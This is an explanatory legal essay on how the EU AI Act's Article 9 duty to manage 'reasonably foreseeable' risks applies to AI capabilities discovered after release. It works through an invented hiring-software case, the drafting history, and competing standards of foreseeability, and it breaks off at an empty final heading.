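# Reasonable foreseeability under the EU AI Act and unpredicted AI capabilities

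## The legal duty and the capabilities it may miss

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. A large part of it concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 9 requires the suppliers of these systems to identify and manage risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable". But developers do not always know what an AI model can do when they release it. Some abilities are discovered only after someone builds a larger version, trains the model further or connects it to other software. It is unclear how far a duty to manage foreseeable risks covers these abilities.

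Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications using a large language model licensed from a bigger developer. Before launch, the company checks how well the rankings match those of experienced recruiters and whether they disadvantage women or older applicants. It records and addresses the risks it finds, then puts the product on the market. Eight months later, a customer notices a pattern among the rejected candidates. The model can infer from a CV's wording and gaps that an applicant probably has a chronic illness, and the rankings reflect this. Nobody had tested for this ability because nobody at the company had thought of it. Did the law require the company to manage that risk?

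The case is invented, but the setting is ordinary. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Commission also notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision was unfair, so an ability like this one could affect rankings for a long time before anyone noticed.

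Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the company is the "provider" because it develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The employer that uses the software is the "deployer". The developer of the language model is also a provider, but of a model, and different rules apply to it.

### Systems and models

The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that an AI model becomes an AI system only once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and others can build it into many different systems. Large language models are the usual example.

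The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains. Article 9 is one of the rules for systems.

A system can enter the high-risk class in two ways:

- through a product: the system is a safety component of a product under one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or is such a product itself, and the product needs a conformity assessment by a third party. Medical devices are an example;
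- through its use: the system serves one of the specific uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Not every system in an area counts, only those with a listed use.

The hiring software takes the second route because of what the company sells it for. The Act's term for this is the "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A model has no risk class of its own. Article 9 would apply to a CV-sorting program but not to a recipe app, even if both used the same language model with identical capabilities.

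A system's capabilities can affect its classification in one case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, address systems that providers market as suitable for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk ones. The intended purpose of such a system would include those high-risk uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising contradicted the exclusion. On that approach, a newly discovered capability could in principle widen the range of uses that a general-purpose system's provider is responsible for. It would not change the classification of the hiring software, which is already high-risk.

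Chapter V of the Act sets the rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most must also keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these last two duties unless the model carries "systemic risk". This is a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and providers of models that carry it must also assess and mitigate it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as carrying systemic risk.

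In the hiring case, the two companies have different duties. The software company must manage the risks of its system, but it did not train the model and may know little about it. The developer knows the model far better, but it has a duty to assess risk only if the model is advanced enough, and that duty concerns large-scale harm. Unfair rankings in one recruitment product may fall well short of that. The information the developer must pass on is meant to close this gap, but it cannot cover an ability that the developer has not found either.

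The software company usually doesn't take on the developer's duties by adapting the model, either. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few modifications currently do.

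### What applies, and since when

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. They did not. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave as its reasons that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. With that change the main dates, most of them from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

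| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 9, begin for stand-alone systems with a listed use, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

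The content of the risk management duty stayed as it was; the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns its clients not to read the delay as permission to wait. There is an important exception for older systems, however. If a provider has a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once the provider significantly changes its design. The exception covers a whole type and model, so one unit sold in time is enough to shelter later units of the same design. (Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.)

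Whether Article 9 applies to the hiring software could depend on when its language model became able to infer illness. Suppose the company first sold the software in November 2027. If the model had the ability from the start, discovering it later would not change the design, and Article 9 would still not apply. If the ability came with a newer model that the company swapped in during 2028, the swap might well be a significant change, and the full set of duties would then apply.

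The model track is already in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a press report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission's questions reportedly include how the companies have changed their risk assessment since the incidents.

Article 9 of the AI Act does not bind anyone yet and no court has applied it, so any reading of its phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is for now an argument about how the words ought to work. There is little official guidance. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, and the European Commission acknowledges in them that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. At that point the Commission had not yet issued guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves. *Supporting the implementation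 of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the documents the Commission planned for 2026. Standards would help more, because the Act presumes a system complies with a requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

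Two official texts bear indirectly on the hiring case. One is an answer in which the European Commission discusses AI systems that evolve. It writes that, for high-risk systems, such developments "should be anticipated and addressed within the risk management framework". This supports the view that the software company should have looked ahead. But the answer is informal advice, and an ability the model had from the start is not clearly a development.

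Recital 37 of the amending regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. This makes it hard for a provider to argue that unpredictability alone takes a risk outside those requirements. But a recital explains a law without creating a duty, and this one was written to show how the Act fits with product safety law. A provider can also foresee that a model will behave unpredictably without foreseeing any particular thing it will do.

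Another provision of the Act uses a foreseeability test. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Cooley, the ban covers systems built for that purpose and also any system for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of features that include its training and capabilities, if the provider has no adequate safeguards. The legislators explicitly tied foreseeability to capability in this ban, but they had already named the harm, which makes it much easier for providers to foresee.

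### Four technical terms

An "emergent capability" is an ability that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models did not predict. People often use the term more loosely for any surprising ability, but an ability can be surprising for other reasons.

One of them is "fine-tuning", the further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. The software company might fine-tune its language model on several thousand old applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Another is "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. With scaffolding, the hiring program could look up applicants online or write to their referees. People often call the result an AI agent. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission expects that an agent will typically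 contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

"Elicitation" is systematic work to bring out the full range of what a model can do, so that tests do not understate it. A tester who types in a few plain questions may see much less than one who tries many phrasings, supplies tools and fine-tunes the model for the task. Without this work, readers of a test report cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or nobody has managed to bring it out. The hiring model may have been able to infer illness all along, in which case the company needed better testing rather than a forecast.

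### Existence, timing and harm

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A capability is therefore not a risk until someone connects it with a harm. This matters when a provider claims that nobody could have foreseen what happened, because the claim could be about whether the capability would exist, when it would appear, or what harm it would do, and the arguments differ in each case.

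Suppose first that no one had reported a language model inferring illness from a CV, and the provider failed to foresee that the capability would exist. The provider's defence looks strongest in this case, but it depends on whether reasonable testing would have revealed the capability and whether the law expects providers to look for capabilities that no one has described.

Now suppose researchers had already found the ability in larger models, and the provider expected it to reach its own product in three or four years. The ability arrived after eight months, with an update from the developer. The provider can hardly claim the risk was unforeseeable, since it foresaw the risk and misjudged only the timing. It can argue that the probability over the first year seemed low and that it set its priorities accordingly. That argument is about how much the provider should have done and how soon,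 and an honest but wrong forecast may count somewhat in the provider's favor.

A provider can also know about a capability but fail to foresee the harm. Suppose the provider's testers had found the ability before launch and set it aside because the program shows recruiters only a score. An employer then runs its existing staff through the program to decide whom to dismiss. The provider knew the program already had the capability but did not foresee how people would use the program. The Act's concept for this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Evidence that the capabilities of AI models are hard to predict would not help this provider.

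A provider may also be able to foresee a harm without foreseeing the capability that causes it, which is a problem for the defence even in its best case. Employers turned away sick applicants long before there were language models, so a provider could foresee that hiring software might do the same without knowing how. If foreseeing the harm in general terms is enough, the provider should have compared outcomes for applicants with and without health conditions, and it might have caught the problem without knowing about the capability behind it. If the law requires foresight of the particular route from capability to harm, the provider has a much better case. The strength of the defence therefore depends largely on how specifically one has to describe a risk before asking whether anyone could have foreseen it.

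## What Article 9 requires, step by step

Article 9 requires the provider to set up a risk management system, document it, and keep reviewing and updating it throughout the life of the AI system. Paragraph 2 divides this work into four steps, and foreseeability plays a different role in each. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as of late July 2026.

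| Step | What the provider must do | What must be reasonably foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Point (a) | Identify and analyse risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from using the system for its intended purpose | The risk, unless it is already known |
| Point (b) | Estimate and evaluate the risks that "may emerge" in intended use and in misuse | The misuse, but not the risk |
| Point (c) | Evaluate other risks that data collected after release bring to light | Nothing |
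| Point (d) | Adopt measures to address the risks identified under point (a) | The risk, unless it is already known, because of the link to point (a) |

The Act does not define the verbs in this list. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) took definitions from an international guide for writing safety standards, which describes a very similar process. Identifying risks means systematically searching the available information for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Estimating a risk means working out how probable and severe the harm is, and evaluating a risk means deciding whether it is acceptable. Schuett was writing about the 2021 proposal, but the final Act uses the same verbs. In the hiring case, the hazard is the model's ability to infer illness, and the harm is that employers reject people for being ill.

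That case falls under point (a) because employers were using the software to rank applicants, as the company intended. Before launch, the company had to identify the problem only if it was known or reasonably foreseeable. Once the customer reported it, the risk was known, and point (a) covers known risks whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

Point (b) applies the words "reasonably foreseeable" to misuse, but describes the risks only as those that "may emerge". For intended use, these are probably the risks that the provider has already identified under point (a). Read literally, point (b) would also oblige the provider to evaluate the unforeseeable risks of intended use, but nobody can estimate the probability of a harm they have not thought of.

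Point (a) does not mention misuse, so if point (b) is to have any effect there, the provider must look for the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them. If the hiring company can foresee that employers will use the program to choose whom to dismiss, it must work out what could go wrong in that use. On the wording alone, a provider that could foresee the misuse could not defend itself by showing that the particular harm was unforeseeable.

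In Article 9, "may emerge" seems to mean only "arise". The words may remind people who work on AI of emergent capabilities, but the phrase was already in the 2021 proposal, and nothing in the drafts of the article connects it with the abilities of models.

Point (c) has no foreseeability test. It covers "other" risks, which must mean risks the first two steps missed. The only condition is that they show up in data from post-market monitoring (the provider's review of experience after release). As Schuett noted, point (c) covers even unforeseeable misuse once the provider has data showing that it happens.

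### How the wording changed

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The Council, which represents member state governments, and the European Parliament each adopted amendments and then negotiated a common text. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a September note, sets out the three positions next to the compromise negotiators had reached by then.

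| Version | Risks to identify under point (a) | Point (b) | Risks that measures under point (d) must address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "known and foreseeable" | Included | Not specified |
| Council, December 2022 | Known and foreseeable, and "most likely to occur" given the intended purpose | Deleted | Not specified |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Known and "reasonably foreseeable", in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Deleted | Those under (a) and (b) |
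| Draft compromise, September 2023 | As in Parliament's version | Deleted | Those under (a) and (b) |
| Final Act | Known and "reasonably foreseeable", in intended use only | Included | Those under (a) |

The 2021 wording made no allowance for how hard a foreseeable risk might be to find. The Council's version would have required much less. Its phrase "most likely to occur" covers probability but not severity, so a provider could have ignored a rare but very severe harm. It would also have excluded most unfamiliar capabilities, because nobody can show that a harm is among the most likely if it depends on an ability nobody has observed.

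The final Act mostly follows Parliament on this point. It covers reasonably foreseeable risks that the system "can pose", whether or not they are likely. Negotiators dropped Parliament's references to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, which leaves health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can fairly argue from this history that the legislators did not want it to look for every foreseeable risk, but not that they wanted it to consider only probable ones.

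Parliament also tried to limit point (c) to emerging risks "as described in point (a)", which would have applied the foreseeability test to risks discovered after release. The reference to point (a) was still in the September 2023 draft but is not in the final Act. Its omission makes it hard to argue that a provider may ignore post-market evidence of a risk because the risk was unforeseeable at launch.

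### Measures for a risk discovered late

The provider must also act on the risks it evaluates, but the Act is inconsistent about which risks this covers. Point (d) requires measures for the risks "identified pursuant to point (a)". Article 9(5)(a), which covers how to choose those measures, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Paragraph 2 also includes the risks of misuse in point (b) and the risks from post-market data in point (c).

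On a narrow reading, the provider must take measures only against the risks covered by point (d). It must evaluate risks that come from misuse or appear in post-market data, but Article 9 does not require it to do anything more about them. Article 9(5) can be read consistently with this, because it opens by referring to the measures in point (d) and may regulate only measures that point (d) already requires. On a wide reading, the provider must reduce every risk identified at any step of the process.

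The drafting history favours the wide reading. In the European Union's published list of Parliament's amendments, one amendment deletes point (b), but another makes point (d) refer to "points a and b". The negotiators copied this mistake into their draft. It mattered little then, because point (a) covered foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In the final Act, point (b) is back and foreseeable misuse has moved there, but point (d) refers only to point (a). The most likely explanation is that someone corrected the faulty reference without accounting for the return of point (b).

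The legislators probably wanted providers to reduce the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, which gives the Act's own explanation of Article 9, providers should implement mitigation measures for the risks of AI systems "in light of their intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse".

The phrase "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" also suggests that the duty to reduce risks was meant to include those discovered after release. The phrase came from the Council, whose version had no point (b). The only evaluation left in its paragraph 2 was the one in point (c), of risks found in post-market data, so "evaluated" could hardly have referred to anything else. This is an inference from the drafts, and the Council may simply have used a stock expression.

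The main argument for the narrow reading is legal certainty. Point (d) is explicit, a recital cannot override it, and a provider facing a fine can expect a court to apply the text as written. Point (c) would still have a use on this reading, since the Act has separate rules on correcting problems after release.

In the hiring case, both readings eventually lead to the same result. Once the customer reports the problem, it is a known risk of intended use. The process is continuous, so at the next review the company must identify the risk under point (a) and then adopt measures under point (d), though Article 9 sets no deadline for that review. The readings differ when an employer uses the program to choose whom to dismiss. Point (a) never covers that risk, however well known it becomes, because it arises outside the intended purpose.

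Neither reading helps the applicants whom employers rejected in the eight months before the discovery. Whether the company should have acted sooner depends on whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable under point (a).

### Misuse and connected systems

The definition of misuse in Article 3(13) does not require bad intent. A manager who runs staff through a recruitment tool to save time is misusing it in this sense. Under the definition as published by the European Commission, misuse can arise through "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", and those systems expressly include other AI.

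The reference to other systems is the strongest basis in the text for covering abilities that come from scaffolding. Suppose an employer connects the hiring program to an AI agent that can search the web. The agent adds applicants' social media posts to their CVs, and the rankings begin to reflect who is pregnant. The hiring program had never processed such posts and the agent does not rank anyone, so the ability comes from the combination. A provider that studied only its own product would miss it. The 2021 proposal already mentioned "other systems", and Parliament added "including other AI systems" in 2023.

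It is unclear whether the interaction itself has to be foreseeable, because "reasonably foreseeable" could grammatically apply to both human behaviour and interaction, or only to human behaviour. If it applied only to human behaviour, providers would be responsible for every possible combination of their product with other software. A court would probably apply it to both, since the Act is defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

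Even so, the provider only has to be able to foresee the connection. Employers routinely connect business software to other software, so a company that sells a hiring program in 2027 should expect that customers may attach an agent to it. Point (b) then requires the company to evaluate the risks that may emerge, and the obvious way to do so is to test the program with an agent attached. The company has this duty even if it did not predict the ability to infer pregnancy.

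The definition of misuse covers only use outside the intended purpose, which under the Act includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider sets out in its instructions and sales material. Attaching an agent can therefore be misuse even though the employer is still using the program to rank applicants. If the provider's instructions state that the program works on CVs alone, attaching an agent is misuse and point (b) applies. If the provider advertises that the program works with agents, attaching one is intended use and point (a) applies. Point (a) also applies to scaffolding that the provider builds into the product, because it is part of the provider's own system and not another one. The provider has to consider the risk in each case, although on the narrow reading it must adopt measures only if point (a) applies.

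Fine-tuning by a customer fits the definition less well. It changes the model instead of connecting it to another system, so it has to qualify as foreseeable human behaviour.

Recital 65 describes foreseeable misuse slightly differently from the definition. Providers should cover uses that can reasonably be expected from "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. This sounds narrower, since an attentive person can foresee plenty of behaviour that is not readily predictable. But a recital cannot narrow the wording of an article, and this sentence does not deal with interaction between systems. The recital also refers to the system's "specific characteristics", which surely include a well-known ability. If everyone knows that a program can draft convincing letters, people will predictably use it to draft letters.

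Elsewhere, the recital more broadly covers risks from interaction between the system and "the environment within which it operates", which includes more than other software. That environment could include applicants who learn to write their CVs for the program instead of for the recruiter.

According to the recital on the European Commission's page, addressing foreseeable misuse also should not require "specific additional training" of the system, though the recital encourages providers to consider it. This exception does not apply to intended use. A company would not have to retrain a model to remove an ability that is harmful only in misuse, but it could still block connections to outside tools, restrict what users can enter, or warn deployers.

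### Risks the provider may leave out

Article 9(3) restricts the whole Article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council introduced this restriction. Schuett pointed out in 2022 that it would limit the types of risk providers are responsible for.

Article 9(3) may exclude few risks in practice. A warning to deployers counts as technical information, and most risks become smaller if deployers know about them. The hiring company may be unable to retrain a model it licenses, but it can remove employment gaps from CVs before the model reads them, or tell employers what the rankings may reflect. It cannot warn anyone about an ability it has not discovered, but it can take general precautions, such as limiting the information and tools available to the model, without knowing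 exactly what they will prevent. Article 9(3) therefore does not automatically exclude risks from unknown abilities.

Article 9(5) requires the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures to be acceptable. Schuett concluded from the 2021 proposal that a provider who cannot achieve this must stop developing and deploying the system. But Article 9(3) seems to exclude risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce at all, even the worst ones, so the provider could argue that they do not count towards the remaining risk. A court would probably resist this argument, for example by treating the decision to leave out a dangerous function as a design measure.

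The Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from the EU's rules on medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, considered this unworkable because it left no room for considering cost. They report that when the Commission insisted on a similarly strict reading for medical devices, some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. They preferred Parliament's version, which required providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and to judge reasonably whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The final Act adopted the "technically feasible" wording but not the requirement to judge the remaining risk reasonably.

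Article 9(5) requires both the risk from each hazard and the overall risk of the system to be judged acceptable. Assessing each hazard does little about an undiscovered ability, because the provider will not have listed it. Assessing the overall risk may help more, because a provider that has barely explored what its model can do has little basis for calling that risk acceptable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the Act's main requirements to the uncertainty of a risk as well as its severity, which would support this argument, but Article 9 itself does not mention uncertainty.

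### Testing against known hazards

Article 9(6) to (8) requires providers to test their systems, but not specifically for new hazards. Providers must use the tests to choose the best risk management measures and to make sure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. They must test before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose.

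For example, the hiring company might decide that the program must agree with experienced recruiters in 85% of cases, and that women's chance of reaching the shortlist must be at least 90% of men's. Such tests work well for problems that someone already has in mind, but the program could pass both and still infer that an applicant is ill. In elicitation, the tester usually starts by exploring what the model can do, and often knows only afterwards what would have been worth measuring.

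A provider can partly avoid this problem by measuring harm instead of ability, for instance by comparing outcomes for applicants with and without chronic illnesses. Article 9(9) gives providers a reason to do so, because it requires them to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. People with chronic illnesses may well be one of those groups.

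The drafting history of these paragraphs is mixed. Parliament wanted metrics that also suited foreseeable misuse. The Council of the European Union's note has those words in square brackets, which marked points still open in September 2023, and the final Act omits them. The 2021 proposal referred to "preliminarily defined" metrics, and Schuett suggested that the drafters chose this phrase because metrics that worked in the past might not suit the future. The final Act has "prior defined" instead, which only means that the metrics must be defined before the test. However, the final Act also removed the 2021 proposal's limit, under which testing did not need to go beyond what the intended purpose required.

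Schuett observed that the risk management process runs for the system's whole life, while the duty to test applies only during development and before release. If a provider gives the model new tools a year after launch, the testing rules do not clearly require new tests, although the regular review under paragraph 2 may make them necessary.

These provisions do not settle how hard a provider must look for unknown abilities. The duty to identify risks under point (a) is separate from the duty to test, and the Act does not prescribe a method for identifying them. Schuett mentions lists of known types of harm, databases of past incidents and scenario analysis as possible methods. If the law requires elicitation, it does so through point (a), since a risk may be reasonably foreseeable because a competent tester would have found it.

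### Dangerous abilities unrelated to the purpose

Suppose the language model in the hiring program can also find security holes in software well enough to help a criminal break into computers. This ability has nothing to do with ranking applicants. Does Article 9 apply to it?

Point (a) does not cover the ability, because ranking CVs does not use it. Article 9 covers the risks a system can pose, and a model may have abilities that the system never uses. Whether point (b) applies depends on the product's design. If recruiters can only upload CVs and read scores, it is hard to foresee anyone using the program to attack computers. If a chat window passes any question to the model, the company should expect people to ask about other things. A connection open to other software has much the same effect, because the definition of misuse includes interaction with other systems. Article 9(3) would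 not exclude the risk, because the company could close either channel.

The Article therefore does not cover a dangerous capability as such. It covers the foreseeable uses that would bring the capability out.

In 2026, the member state holding the Council's presidency tried to make the link to purpose more explicit. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating note from April, contains a draft Article 9(3a) under which providers would not have had to identify risks "manifestly not posed by the intended purpose" of their system. The presidency wanted to spare makers of machinery, for example, from analysing fundamental rights that their products do not affect. Parliament replied that the package containing this proposal was not sufficient, and the current Article 9 has no paragraph 3a.

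Its absence proves little, because the presidency had described it as a clarification of what the Act already meant. The accompanying draft recital is more informative, because it preserved providers' "obligations" concerning foreseeable misuse and the risks identified through post-market monitoring. The presidency evidently thought that such risks came with their own duties, which fits the wide reading of Article 9(5)(a) better than the narrow one. However, "obligations" could also refer to duties elsewhere in the Act.

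Because Article 9 ties risk to use, it only partly covers deliberate abuse. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* finds that the Act covers malicious uses of AI unevenly, with significant gaps and some risks that only other laws or international initiatives address. Article 9's coverage is similarly uneven. If the hiring program has a chat window, its provider must evaluate the risk that someone will use the model for hacking, but if it has only an upload form, the provider may have no such duty until post-market data show that someone has bypassed the form.

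## What counts as reasonably foreseeable

The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse repeats the phrase without explaining it, and technical standards may not help much. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes EN 18228, a new standard that turns Article 9 into a structured process. VDE summarizes the duty as covering "all foreseeable risks", which omits "reasonably", the word that providers and regulators are most likely to argue about. A standard of this kind can require a provider to look for risks and record what it finds, but it probably won't specify how long to keep looking, because the Commission asked the standards bodies for general rules rather than rules for particular uses.

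Legal scholars have proposed several readings. A risk might be reasonably foreseeable if investigation could detect it, if an informed average risk manager would think of it, if looking for it is worth the cost, or if the state of the art would reveal it. These readings differ on how hard a provider should have looked, but none excuses a provider merely because it did not think of the risk.

### What investigation could detect

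Schuett separates known risks from foreseeable ones. A risk is known if the harm has happened before or is certain to happen. This depends on what an organisation could find out with reasonable effort, so a risk recorded in a public database of AI incidents counts as known even if the provider has never opened the database. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not yet happened but someone can already identify it.

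If the press had widely reported that another company's hiring program marked down applicants with chronic illnesses, the risk would be known to every company selling similar software. Without such a report, the risk would still be foreseeable if the language model could already infer illness at launch, because a suitable test would have shown this.

Schuett argues from the purpose of the law. The Act would fail to protect health, safety and fundamental rights if providers could cause serious harm and then escape responsibility by calling it unforeseeable. But providers also need to know when they may stop looking for risks. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the greater the potential impact of a risk, the more effort a provider must put into foreseeing it. A provider should find it extremely difficult to persuade anyone that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable.

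The Commission's draft guidelines on classification fit this reading. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), whether a use is foreseeable under the guidelines depends on the system's "functionalities and capabilities". But people cannot foresee a use that depends on an undiscovered capability.

A test based on what investigation could detect has no natural limit. With enough time and testers, a provider could find almost any ability that a finished model has, so nearly all of them would be foreseeable. Only abilities that arrived later, for example with an update, would fall outside the test. Schuett was interpreting the 2021 wording, before legislators added the word "reasonably", which must exclude something.

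His rule of thumb sets a limit, but it seems to require the provider to know how serious a risk is before finding it. It works better if the provider judges the potential impact from where the program will be used, which it can do before any testing. A program that decides who gets a job interview can do serious harm whatever its hidden abilities, and a program that adjusts a hospital ventilator can do worse.

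### What an informed average person would foresee

Schneeberger, Hötzendörfer and Tschohl (2025) set the benchmark at what an informed average person would understand if that person were carrying out the risk management.

Courts are familiar with this kind of test from negligence law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote the Principles of European Tort Law, a model text that summarises a possible common European approach. The standard is the conduct of a reasonable person in the circumstances, which depends partly on "the expertise to be expected" of someone who carries on the activity. A start-up that sells hiring software therefore could not defend itself by saying that it was new to AI. The test is also practical, because an expert witness can tell a court what competent people in the business were doing at the time.

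It is less clear which group the average is taken from. The average risk manager at a recruitment software company probably knows discrimination law and the usual fairness statistics. The average tester at a large AI developer would also be skilled at elicitation. The two would foresee very different things. The word "informed" raises the standard towards the tester, but the formula does not define how far.

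Judging foreseeability by the average seller also protects an industry that is careless as a whole. If no seller of hiring software tests whether its product makes inferences about applicants' health, the average seller would not foresee those inferences. A court could still find that the whole industry fell short, but only by using a different standard.

The case is simpler when a provider knows more than average. If its engineers noticed the ability during development, the risk is known, and it doesn't matter what anyone else would have foreseen. This gives providers a reason not to look for risks, because those that find them take on duties that less curious competitors avoid. Schuett's broad definition of "known" reduces this problem, but only for risks that others have already made public.

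### When another test is worth its cost

Under a cost-benefit reading, a provider must keep looking for risks as long as the next step in the search costs less than its expected benefit. This reading takes "reasonably" to refer to reasonable care, which in the economics of tort law means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Here is an example with invented figures. A provider is considering a test that costs €200,000. There is a 2% chance that the test will expose a problem that would otherwise cause €20 million of harm, and fixing the problem would avert 80% of that harm. The expected benefit is the probability multiplied by the harm and by the share averted:

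0.02 × €20,000,000 × 0.8 = €320,000

This is more than the test costs, so the provider must run it. If the chance is 1%, the expected benefit falls to €160,000 and the provider may skip the test. The break-even point is 1.25%.

The harm in this calculation has to include harm to everyone. If the company counted only its own losses, it would be calculating whether the test was profitable. Strictly, the company should also subtract the cost of the fix. If the fix costs €7 million, finding the problem saves €9 million instead of €16 million. The expected benefit at 2% is then €180,000, and the test is no longer required.

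A more serious harm justifies a longer search. If the harm is €200 million and the fix costs nothing, the break-even probability falls to one in eight hundred. This agrees with Schuett's rule of thumb, but the economic case for cost-benefit analysis also gives a reason not to take the rule too far. When a provider explores a model without a particular risk in mind, one more experiment always has some small chance of revealing something terrible, so a duty to pursue every such chance would never end.

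The larger difficulty is estimating the 2%. A lift manufacturer can estimate such a figure from decades of failures, but the provider of a new model has no such figure for an ability that nobody has noticed. If the provider can only narrow the chance to between 0.5% and 3%, the expected benefit is between €80,000 and €480,000, and the rule is inconclusive. The provider also makes the estimate itself, and a low figure saves it money.

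A provider could estimate the chance that a test will find something serious by counting how often similar tests on similar models have done so. If three of the last two hundred did, the provider could start from 1.5%, which is enough to require the test. Companies would have to share their test records, and a new generation of models may not behave like the last one.

Another way is to weight the calculation towards safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think that costs and risks should not count equally and that uncertainty should be resolved in favour of precaution. They recommend a standard from safety engineering called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which generally excuses people only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the risk, for example, the provider in the example above would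 have to run the test at any probability above roughly 0.42%. It would no longer need to know where in its range the true probability lay. Fraser and Bello y Villarino were discussing how far to reduce risks under the drafts of the Act, but the same weighting could apply to the search for risks.

Chamberlain and Schneeberger et al. both see room for cost-benefit analysis in the Act's move away from the strict wording of 2021. The principle of proportionality also supports this reading. Ebers's *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* traces the principle from the Act's Recital 26 to the EU treaties, which require draft laws to keep burdens on businesses, among others, "minimised and commensurate with the objective". But that requirement is addressed to legislators and gives little guidance on how many tests a company must run.

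Ebers also argues that the Act generally does not allow a provider to weigh a system's risks against its usefulness. This objection does not rule out comparing the price of a test with the harm it might prevent, because a provider can do that without claiming that its product is useful enough to excuse the harm.

The wording of Article 9 is a bigger obstacle to taking cost into account, because "reasonably" qualifies "foreseeable". The Principles of European Tort Law list the foreseeability of damage and the cost of precautions as separate considerations, and one could argue that Article 9(2)(a) mentions only the first. However, the distinction is hard to maintain for AI models, because people learn what a model can do mostly by testing it, and tests cost money. Whether a provider could have foreseen a risk depends on how much testing it had to do, so cost is relevant despite the wording.

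The €20 million figure is also hard to establish, because the harm in the hiring case is that employers turned people away for being ill, which is harder to price than a broken machine. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that courts applying negligence law rarely do this balancing with algebraic precision, since nobody can assign exact values to the outcomes. Courts try instead to avoid an obvious disproportion between the risk and the effort. A court would probably treat Article 9 in the same way, expecting cheap tests for plausible harms but not expensive tests for remote ones. In cases between these, the parties could use the cost-benefit reading to work out what to argue about, but it wouldn't settle who is right.

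### Precaution and its limits

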